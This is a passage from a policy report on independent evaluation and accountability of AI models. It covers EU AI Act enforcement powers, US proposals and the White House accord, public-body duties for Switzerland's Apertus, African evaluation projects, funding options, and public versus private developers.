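Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can test a model itself instead of relying on evaluators that the company chose. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel.

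The first reason applies to any general-purpose model, so the AI Office could evaluate Apertus, though it could download most of what it needed. The power matters much more with a closed model. The European Commission has issued a regulation on how these evaluations work. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft let the Commission specify access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators whom a company invites can only ask for this access. A provider that refuses the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

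The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) and has mostly used them to request information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so the 24 August date is probably more reliable. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

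After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, some members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU's heads of government in the European Council to see that the Act is fully enforced, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if information requests are not enough. The signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves,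 including how much computing they used.

Checking such declarations takes staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The Commission also has to hear about problems before it can act on them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped get the Act passed, complaining that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

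The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on a model, and whistleblowers. These could matter a good deal to outside evaluators, because a researcher who finds that a training-data summary is false can now take the evidence to the office, which can demand an explanation and impose a fine. A complaint about Apertus would go to the same office.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the Act in July 2026 but did not change the start date of these powers. Its main delays are to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. Those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

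### United States: many proposals and a few laws

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, surveys American proposals for outside assessment of AI in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). They include state and federal legislation, executive action and industry schemes. A companion essay, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, groups the proposals by approach. Some require audits of particular uses, such as hiring. Others would create a market of private verifiers, who certify that a model meets stated requirements. Others would set up a single testing body, have the government approve models before release, or place evaluators inside companies.

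A 2021 New York City law requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

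California has the best-known state law on the most powerful models, in force since January 2026. The heaviest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Training the larger Apertus model took about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations, so the law does not cover it. New York State has passed a similar law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

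Congress has been slower. In September 2026, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. By the end of that month, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as being at an impasse. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) from AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The framework had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July.

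The federal government tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models before release (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House shared the details only with selected companies and had no plans to publish them. It is sensible to keep test questions secret, but outsiders need to see the rules to tell what a model had to do to pass and whether it could have failed.

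### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it.

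The accord gave no dates, but the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Step agreed | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team among the company's own staff | December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside, under contract | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | December 2026 |
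| Minimum standards inside the company for those controls | January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by a board committee (a target) | January 2027 |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in December might help shape those standards, which could improve them, but it would then be judging its own advice. The auditors have no deadline for finishing and no requirement to publish anything. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "aim" to hold it.

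The accord also does not say who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define independence, qualifications or conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does omit these definitions. It would not stop Anthropic from naming Accenture, its business partner, as its auditor. A company could also hire a demanding auditor but give it only a narrow question to answer.

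Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it, and a company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps a displeased president. These companies need the government's goodwill on chips, energy and contracts, so that puts some pressure on them, but how much depends on the president's priorities at the time. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face legal action. According to the accord, its steps might later become law. The accord does not apply to Apertus, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

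### Duties that come with being a public body

EPFL and ETH Zurich have obligations that OpenAI does not, because they are part of the Swiss state. These obligations predate AI and do not depend on how risky a model is.

Switzerland's freedom of information law is probably the most useful to an outside evaluator. Since 2006, it has let anyone request official documents from the federal administration without giving a reason. It covers the two institutes, and CSCS as a unit of ETH Zurich. Someone could request the minutes of a meeting at which the Apertus team decided to release a model, or the criteria for its manual safety tests, which the team withholds. The institutes could refuse on grounds such as security or business secrets, and unfinished documents are exempt. An applicant who disagrees can ask the federal information commissioner to mediate and can then go to court. A fully open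 release leaves out some of the items on Brundage and colleagues' list, and most of these are records of this kind. Interviews with staff are also left out, but the law does not require them because it only gives access to existing documents.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office checks the institutes' accounts and can examine whether they spend public money well. It could ask whether 6 million processor-hours was a reasonable amount of computing to use on Apertus, but measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests would require different skills. Members of parliament can put written questions to the Federal Council, the Swiss government, which has to answer them. The council also sets strategic objectives for the institutes through the ETH Board. These powers give elected politicians some slow, indirect influence over the project's direction, limited by the institutes' academic freedom.

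Procurement law governs what the institutes buy, such as a supercomputer, but covers little of what they build. It is more useful when the state is buying a model, because the state can require test results from any developer, public or private, before it signs. In December 2025, for example, the US budget office told federal agencies to require basic documentation from companies that sell them language models.

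These duties differ between countries. Singapore has no freedom-of-information law, so researchers cannot use one to get records about SEA-LION, even though the project is public. The Swiss rules that cover Apertus do not apply to products that private companies build on it.

No audit office, parliament or information request is widely known to have forced the builders of a public language model to reveal how they tested it. The nearest precedent concerns simpler software. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) examined nine systems used by public bodies and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The auditors did not need an invitation from the bodies that ran the systems, and they reported to parliament. However, they were checking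 tools that officials used on citizens, and no audit office has a settled method for auditing a model that a university gives away to everyone.

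## Who has the money, computers and authority to evaluate a public model?

Apertus's licence lets anyone test the model, but testers still need processors, people who can write test questions in Romansh, and money to pay whoever repeats the work on the next version. Adan and colleagues consider the ability to repeat tests part of independence. They have built a framework, called PAAI after its four dimensions, for finding out who controls these resources.

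| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Power | Who decides what to test and how, and who controls what the test runs on? |
| Access | On what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long? |
| Adequacy | Is the evaluation rigorous, and does it fit the setting it is supposed to inform? |
| Independence | Can the evaluator choose a target, run the test, publish and carry on without anyone's approval? |

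Power over an evaluation has two parts, which different organisations often hold. Design authority is control over which harms and tasks are included, and how results are scored and analysed. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. Design authority can itself be split between a team that controls some of the content and one that controls the framework. For example, a Kenyan team might write ten tasks about phishing while a team in Singapore decides which replies count as harmful.

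### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues looked for documented evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They found more than 200 possible sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They also coded the roles of ten public AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises. They sorted the cases by who held each kind of authority and found four configurations.

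| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration (4 projects) | Others, or shared | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which wrote tasks for a test that Singapore ran |
| Dependent innovation (5 projects) | The evaluator | Others, or none | Uhura, an African-designed test that ran on credits from OpenAI |
| Constrained independence (3 projects) | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition on processors that a grant paid for |
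| Execution without design (joint exercises only) | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office, which ran cybersecurity tests that other institutes had designed |

Uhura shows how a team can control the questions in an evaluation but little else. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, translated two English tests, one of science and one of truthfulness, into six African languages and gave them to OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' commercial services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results, but it could see only the models' answers, and either company could have cut off its access.

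Lack of hardware was not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study, and researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and did all the analysis. The whole study ran on one consumer graphics card. Sunbird's study used only about 20 processor-hours, which would cost about $40 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

The main finding is that African evaluators who had authority over an evaluation's design but not its infrastructure were never more than partly independent. Only two projects rated high for independence, Sunbird and SAfriSenti (a South African collection of labelled tweets), and both controlled their own resources. SAfriSenti used university computers and paid for extra cloud time, though it relied on volunteers to label the tweets.

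This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into their definitions, because they define independence to include being able to run and repeat a test. The three projects that had design authority but no infrastructure authority and ran models (Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench) all came from Masakhane. The coding also looks uneven. AfroBench and the South African company Lelapa AI both ran on cloud credits, but Adan and colleagues count Lelapa's credits as partial infrastructure authority and AfroBench's as none.

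"Independence" here mostly means freedom from suppliers. Sunbird trained the speech models it evaluated, so it is not a third-party evaluator despite its high rating. The cases are better for showing how dependence comes about than for measuring how common it is.

### Kenya and the joint exercises

A shortage of money at African institutions may explain the African results. The three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, were a check on this because most of the institutes in them belong to rich countries. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models.

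Kenya's part grew between February and July 2025. In February its institute marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, while Singapore ran the models on its own platform. In July the institute also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and wrote the marking guides. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of both reports, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

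In the July exercise, the people best placed to notice marking errors had little control over the marking system, which may have affected quality. Language models marked the replies, and they disagreed with human markers between 15 and 41 percent of the time, depending on the model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya would have built a better system.

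Canada, a high-income country, has no documented model runs either, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen to concentrate on translation and analysis. The study relies on public documents, which do not show how the institutes divided the work or what their contracts allowed, so an institute may have had a role that no report mentions. Two of the joint exercises also count among the twelve African projects because Kenya took part in them.

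The February exercise matters for public models because it tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. Kenya could run them without either developer's permission.

### An outside team and Apertus

Suppose a university team in Nairobi wants to test whether Apertus will help someone commit mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili. PAAI distinguishes between what the open release gives the team and what the team still has to find.

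| Dimension | What openness settles | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design authority | It can define the harm, write the tasks and set the scoring | People who know both the language and the fraud |
| Infrastructure authority | Nobody can withdraw the model | Processors and money |
| Access | No application, query limit or expiry date for the model | Computing terms that outlast one project |
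| Adequacy | It can use white-box methods and rerun any test | Reliable marking in Kiswahili |
| Independence | It can publish without asking the developers | A funder that will tolerate bad news, and support for testing later versions |

An open model therefore means the team need not depend on the developer, but it may still depend on other organisations. If it runs Apertus on cloud credits, it is roughly in the position of Lelapa, whose independence Adan and colleagues rate as partial. If a grant pays for the same processors, it is closer to Sunbird, whose independence they rate as high.

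Computing is probably the cheapest item. Renting four processors for 100 hours costs $800 at the assumed price. If the team collects 6,000 replies and two people each spend a minute on every reply, marking takes 200 hours and costs $3,000 at an assumed $15 an hour. Employing three people for a year to design the test, repeat it and deal with the developers might cost $120,000. Computing would then be less than 1 percent of the total. Retraining the model would increase that share, but a test like the one in Nairobi doesn't require it.

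None of the twelve African projects had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but the public record does not mention it having its own computers. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of money, computing and model access, each with its own application. Having several sources protects a project if it offends one funder, but the applications take a lot of time.

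### Four ways to pay

An evaluator that loses its support after an unwelcome finding will rarely be told why. It is more likely to be given a general reason, such as the number of strong applications that year.

| Source of support | Who could end it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing programme | The computing centre, or the ministry behind it | Refuse the next allocation of machine time |
| State institute | Ministers or parliament | Cut the budget or narrow the remit |
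| Philanthropic grant | The foundation | Decline to renew |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers, or the companies together | Stop hiring the evaluator, or stop paying in |

Public computing centres commonly give researchers machine time for a fixed period. The obvious machine for testing Apertus is Alps, but CSCS runs Alps and helped to build the model. An evaluator using Alps would therefore depend on a developer of the model for computing, as does someone who tests a company's model on the company's credits. A foreign centre would be better, though the one in Barcelona has its own language model.

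Some public programmes also pass on private resources. In October 2026 the European Commission launched RAISE, which collects pledges of computing, data and model access for scientists. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors. RAISE is meant to support science, not evaluation. If evaluators used it, a team testing Apertus might depend on Mistral, which makes competing models, and a team testing Gemini might depend on Google, its developer.

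A state institute can offer permanent jobs and use its own computers, which is why the UK's institute can test one model after another. But a minister who is proud of a national model may not want the national institute to publish embarrassing results about it. The UK institute has published results on OpenAI's models, but the British government did not build those models, so the results don't show whether a state institute can report freely on its own government's model.

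Grants do better in the PAAI coding because Adan and colleagues count grant-funded resources as the evaluator's own if nobody can withdraw them during the funded period. Sunbird's money from the Hewlett Foundation qualified. That seems right for a single study, but in a programme meant to last ten years, a foundation that can decline to renew has much the same hold over the evaluator as a cloud company does. Grant terms can also stop grantees from withholding findings. The Lacuna Fund, one of IrokoBench's backers, requires open data and public results. Foundations that support public AI are the most likely to pay for tests of Apertus, but after one damaging result they may be the least eager to risk another.

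Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to pay for such assessments. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a big American company pays its financial auditors.

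An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet entry requirements and would rotate so that nobody spent too long with one company. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie see an encouraging precedent in the German inspection associations now called TÜV. These began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a body to inspect boilers.

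The fund would break the link between one company's payment and one assessor's conclusion, but the companies could still act together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions stay voluntary, the companies could respond to a year of harsh reports by giving less the next year, without singling out any assessor. A legal duty to contribute would prevent this.

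It is also a poor fit for public models. The main training run for the larger Apertus costs about $12 million at the assumed price, and 0.05 percent of that is $6,000. This would cover the Nairobi team's processors and marking, but not one person's salary for a year. If the companies' contributions made up the difference, OpenAI and Google would be helping to pay for tests of a public alternative to their products, though the fund's managers would stand between them and the evaluator. For Apertus, it might be better if a model's public funders set aside a fixed share of its budget for outside tests when they approve the project, and handed that money to someone else before anyone knows the results.

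### Plans for a European "CERN for AI"

These questions get harder when several governments build a model together. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has more than 20 member states, which share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Several groups want a similar laboratory for AI, but they disagree about whether it should build its own models or study other developers' models.

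An essay from the British policy institute Chatham House considers a laboratory that would study the safety of companies' models and produce public goods such as tests and auditing tools. CERN, an existing international laboratory, has a governing council with two delegates from each member country, one representing the government and one representing science, and each country has one vote. Because CERN is founded on a treaty and funded directly by governments, it is better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. Similar protection would help an evaluator report bad results. But the new laboratory would depend on companies for access to their models, training data and design details, and Chatham House thinks it would need strong governance to keep the companies from capturing it.

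*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory that would build general-purpose models itself, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The plan, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives more detail than most about who would check the builders.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
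| Member Representative Board | Member countries | Set strategy, choose the director and approve major releases |
| Mission Alignment Board | The Member Representative Board at first; members then propose their successors, subject to its approval | Carry out internal audits and publish parts of them |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | The Member Representative Board | Advise on releases and audit the safety rules |
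| Programme panels | The laboratory's director of research | Evaluate individual research programmes |

The plan has strengths. The two expert boards would report to the member countries instead of management, which could not influence the published parts of the audits. Petropoulos and colleagues also ask for public safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of what models can do while they are still in training. Information could be withheld only for security reasons, and withholding it for any other reason could end a programme.

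But the laboratory or its owners would appoint everyone on the list. The Member Representative Board would operate "without formal external oversight", and its members would answer to their own voters, who have many other issues to vote on.

Outside access would also shrink as the models became more dangerous. The laboratory would first publish its models openly. When that became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms that helped to fund its programmes. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and let others use the model only through its own service. By default, outside evaluators would then have only black-box access to the models that most needed deeper testing, as they do with closed commercial models. The security argument for restricting access is reasonable, but public ownership would not restore deeper access unless the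 laboratory's rules gave evaluators a separate right to it.

Seven countries and the European Commission have meanwhile started something smaller. On 2 December 2026, they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) to build an open, non-profit research laboratory. The initiative starts with more than €1 billion, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of that over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million processor-hours a year from public computers. At the assumed $2 an hour, five years of that time would be worth $1 billion, roughly as much as the private contribution. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier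 research lab*.

EFAI falls short for people who take the comparison with CERN literally. Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, counts purely public funding and freedom from direct control by industry, any one country or the Commission among CERN's strengths, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, makes a similar case for a single independent centre. Private money might make EFAI less dependent on any one government, but a partner with €100 million at stake will not want a public report that the laboratory's first model is unsafe.

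The European Commission has a conflict of interest too. It supports EFAI and has promised to speed up approval of its legal form. It also enforces the AI Act, so if EFAI releases a general-purpose model, the Commission will have to regulate a laboratory it helped to launch. Under the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, the Commission might have a seat on EFAI's governing board and cast the deciding vote in a tie.

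While they are still setting up EFAI, its founders could reserve a small share of its computing for outside evaluation. One-thousandth of the promised computing would be 100,000 processor-hours a year, enough for 250 tests the size of the one in Nairobi. Someone outside the laboratory would need to allocate those hours. Otherwise, evaluators would have the same problem as an evaluator of Apertus who applies to use Alps.

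### Who would have to act on a finding?

Developers can ignore even a well-funded evaluator. The Belfer Center found no documented company response to most of the significant findings it counted about leading companies' models. Builders of public models can be just as unresponsive. Apertus's transparency grade fell with version 1.5, despite its team's promise to the AI Accountability Lab. The lab could publish the grade but had no power of its own to demand an explanation.

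The governance plan by Petropoulos and colleagues does not fill this gap. Its expert boards advise and audit, the member countries decide, and nobody has a duty to answer an outside researcher. The plan does usefully specify in advance which events would trigger extra controls. For instance, if a model passes a set level of skill in biology, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely. These triggers could also cover outside findings, so that a confirmed result above the threshold would lead to the agreed measure no matter who produced it.

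Transport safety offers a milder model. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot order the government to act, but when it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. These replies are public. A similar rule for Apertus would require the team to say whether it accepted a finding, what it would change and when. The team could then warn users, publish a filter or correct the next version.

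The rule would need a limit, since a small university team cannot write a formal reply to everyone who tests its model with a dozen prompts. It could apply automatically to evaluators with an official mandate. Other researchers could send their results to a public office, which would pass on those that another team had reproduced. Reproducing a result is fairly easy with a fully open model.

### Choosing the evaluator

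The Swiss state pays for Apertus through the ETH Board, which also supervises the two institutes that lead the project. An evaluator chosen by the ETH Board or the institutes would know that the people it was judging had given it the work. A similar conflict of interest may explain why EPFL and UNICC interpreted their results in the model's favour.

Parliament or the national audit office would be a better choice to appoint the evaluators. Neither needs to know how to test a language model. The audit office could keep a list of qualified teams, including foreign ones, and pick one at random, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors to factories. The money would come from a multi-year budget line that the model's builders do not control. The builders could object to a team with a real conflict of interest, such as a competing model, but could not propose a replacement. A second team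 would recheck a sample of the results.

Countries could also test each other's public models. The joint exercises show that institutes can divide up this work, but pairs of countries might go easy on each other. They would have less incentive to do so under a rotation in which no two countries test each other's models. Each evaluator should also run the models itself and set its own scoring. Otherwise, the country with the computers will decide what the test means, as it did for Kenya.

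The choice of official evaluator matters less for Apertus than for most models, because a team that isn't chosen can still download the weights and publish what it finds. If EFAI or a future CERN for AI keeps its most capable models closed, whoever appoints the evaluator will also decide who can examine those models' weights.

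## Do private developers lack accountability because they are private?

The usual case for public AI starts from the fact that a few companies own the strongest models and much of the computing power, data and cloud services behind them. It assumes that public control and openness go together, so a public laboratory that kept its best model closed would not fit it.

### The argument

The Public AI Network complains mostly that the public has little control over private developers. It says few firms ask the public to take part while they develop a product, few change course when the public disapproves, and those with investors have to pursue a return. In the Network's view, regulation helps only partly, because it lets a society restrain developers but not direct them, and companies can leave a market whose rules they dislike.

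Sieker and colleagues put more weight on oversight, which they think is weak when a handful of firms hold the most advanced systems. Their publisher, Bertelsmann Stiftung, says in *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance* that corporate consolidation makes it harder for public bodies to evaluate models independently and reproduce results. In *Policy 101*, a short primer from Harvard, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir make the milder claim that concentration raises concerns about accountability.

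Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Private developers answer to their owners, not to the public.
2. They control what outsiders see of their models.
3. Outsiders therefore cannot judge them.
4. Public developers answer to the public and show their work, so outsiders can judge them.
5. Private developers are therefore less accountable, and the reason is that they are private.

Nobody quoted here says outright that private developers lack accountability because they are private. The Public AI Network wants "binding and meaningful oversight" of public builders too, and Schneier and colleagues ask for political oversight of them and for public participation.

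The definition of "public" can also make the argument circular. If a model counts as public only when its main components are open to all, then outsiders can inspect every public model by definition, whoever owns it. Testing the argument requires looking at ownership separately from openness.

### Whom developers answer to

The claim about owners is true but incomplete. Owners can dismiss a company's directors and users can't, but companies also answer to courts, regulators and customers. Sieker and colleagues give a copyright example, in which developers trained early models on Books3, a collection of 183,000 books from pirate websites, and eventually stopped under pressure from rights holders. The pressure had limited effect, since Meta reportedly trained on LibGen, a similar pirate library, as late as 2024.

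Private developers may be more exposed than public bodies to some of these sanctions. A company loses income as soon as a paying customer gives up on its chatbot, whereas the builders of Apertus lose no sale when someone stops using it, and any effect on their next grant will be slow and indirect. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach both kinds of developer, but a fine on a state university comes largely out of public money. However, customers can only punish faults they notice, such as a wrong answer about train times. They probably won't notice that a model was trained on their medical records.

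Public developers do seem to have more freedom from commercial pressure. The team behind GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, says being part of TNO, the Netherlands' applied research organisation, left room for choices that were not purely commercial. It says it never seriously discussed lowering its privacy standard, even though more data usually means a better model. These are the team's own claims, reported in *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by Privacy First, the group behind the Dutch Privacy Awards, which had honoured the project. They are still believable, because the project gave up a lot of data it could lawfully have used.

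### Separating ownership from openness

GPT-NL is also the best available example of a state-funded model that outsiders can't freely inspect. TNO is building it with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to TNO's *GPT‑NL*, the state has put €13.5 million into the project. TNO publishes the source code and detailed information about the data, but releases the weights only under a controlled licence.

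TNO planned to publish only metadata for the copyrighted text in GPT-NL's training data, such as newspaper archives. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report from February, describes pilots with a few organisations and expects researchers to get access in the second half of the year. In late June, Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) reported that the model was still not public and that nobody with access had commented on the record about its performance. In November, TNO was trying out the model in newsrooms with the publisher DPG Media.

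| Builder | Fully open | Weights or data withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Apertus: anyone can run the weights, rebuild the data and repeat the tests | GPT-NL, as of June 2026: anyone can read the code and documentation, but only selected partners can use the model |
| Private organisation | OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute: much the same as Apertus | GPT-6.2 Astra: customers can query the product and read the system card; invited evaluators see more |

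How much outsiders can check about a model depends mostly on how open it is and little on who owns it. Researchers can check almost the same things about Apertus and OLMo, which have different kinds of owner. They can check far more about Apertus than about GPT-NL, although both are publicly funded. In June 2026, an outsider could learn more about OpenAI's products by opening an account than they could about GPT-NL's answers.

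Four hand-picked models cannot show how often public bodies choose openness, but they do show that public ownership doesn't guarantee it and private ownership doesn't prevent it. Some models are also neither fully open nor fully closed. In early December 2026 the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and "a large part" of its training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). That is nearly fully open, but a search for leaked test questions would miss any in the unpublished data.

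Outsiders can judge private developers to some extent, even when their models are closed. Evaluators had published more than 1,100 distinct findings about leading companies' models by August 2026. Ownership matters more for how a company reached its decisions, which outsiders mostly can't judge. Swiss freedom of information law lets anyone request the Apertus team's meeting minutes, but no such law covers OpenAI or the Allen Institute.

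### Builders who grade themselves

Outsiders have learned what they know about GPT-NL's quality from its builders. Edwin Rijgersberg led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025. TNO quietly put test results in a technical document late that year, and Rijgersberg compared them with the scores of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of the three models beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch-language tests, and GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge.

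Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open data, added the 8-billion-parameter Apertus to the comparison. Apertus is smaller than GPT-NL, and nobody trained it specially for Dutch, but it scored higher on all four tests. Most of its scores came from EuroEval, a public leaderboard that can include Apertus because anyone can run it. For GPT-NL there were only TNO's own figures. (Open Future blames the project's refusal to use text without permission. It wants a levy on commercial AI in place of licensing deals, so that explanation suits it, and it concedes that the two models differ in other ways.)

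GPT-NL's product manager, Saskia Lensink, said in TNO's progress report in February that the model did better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3" at some tasks, including summarising. But in Open Future's comparison, GPT-NL scored lowest on summarising, below GPT-3.5. Lensink may have meant an older OpenAI model, another test or a later version of GPT-NL, and the published scores predate the last stage of training. A researcher with the weights could probably resolve the discrepancy in a few days.

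The first five pilots of GPT-NL may not settle the question. Two are at TNO and the forensic institute, which are building the model, and the others include Gem, a chatbot that almost thirty Dutch municipalities use. Comparing GPT-NL with models already in use is a sensible test, but public bodies are building the model, testing it and deciding whether to adopt it. The joint audit of Apertus by EPFL and UNICC also combined these roles, though outsiders could at least rerun that work.

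GPT-NL is more accountable than Apertus to the publishers and archives that supply its training text. They can join a Content Board, which has a say in the project's future, and contributors share half of the net licence revenue. Newspapers have no comparable say over Apertus. GPT-NL's controlled licence partly serves these suppliers too, because TNO can tell users when a contributor withdraws its text, but the licence also keeps evaluators out. Like many companies, a developer can be accountable to its suppliers but closed to everyone else.

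Full openness would not have created a duty to respond either. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls openness a tool and not a cure. It thinks the law should enforce accountability, with public audits and outside scrutiny. It also suggests that governments attach conditions to their funding, such as open licences and public governance. A government can set these funding conditions before it pays for a model, but it can't impose them on a private laboratory it doesn't fund.

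### State evaluators and Chinese models

The argument depends on public bodies judging AI models fairly as well as building them. American tests of Chinese models are a useful check on this, because the U.S. government clearly cares who wins. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

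CAISI's first report on DeepSeek found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, included the Commerce Secretary's claim that "American AI dominates", which is an odd thing for an impartial laboratory to publish with its results. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, included a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score", according to NIST's page. Testing whether a Chinese model repeats the party's line is legitimate, but a test built around one government's views can't detect deference to any other government.

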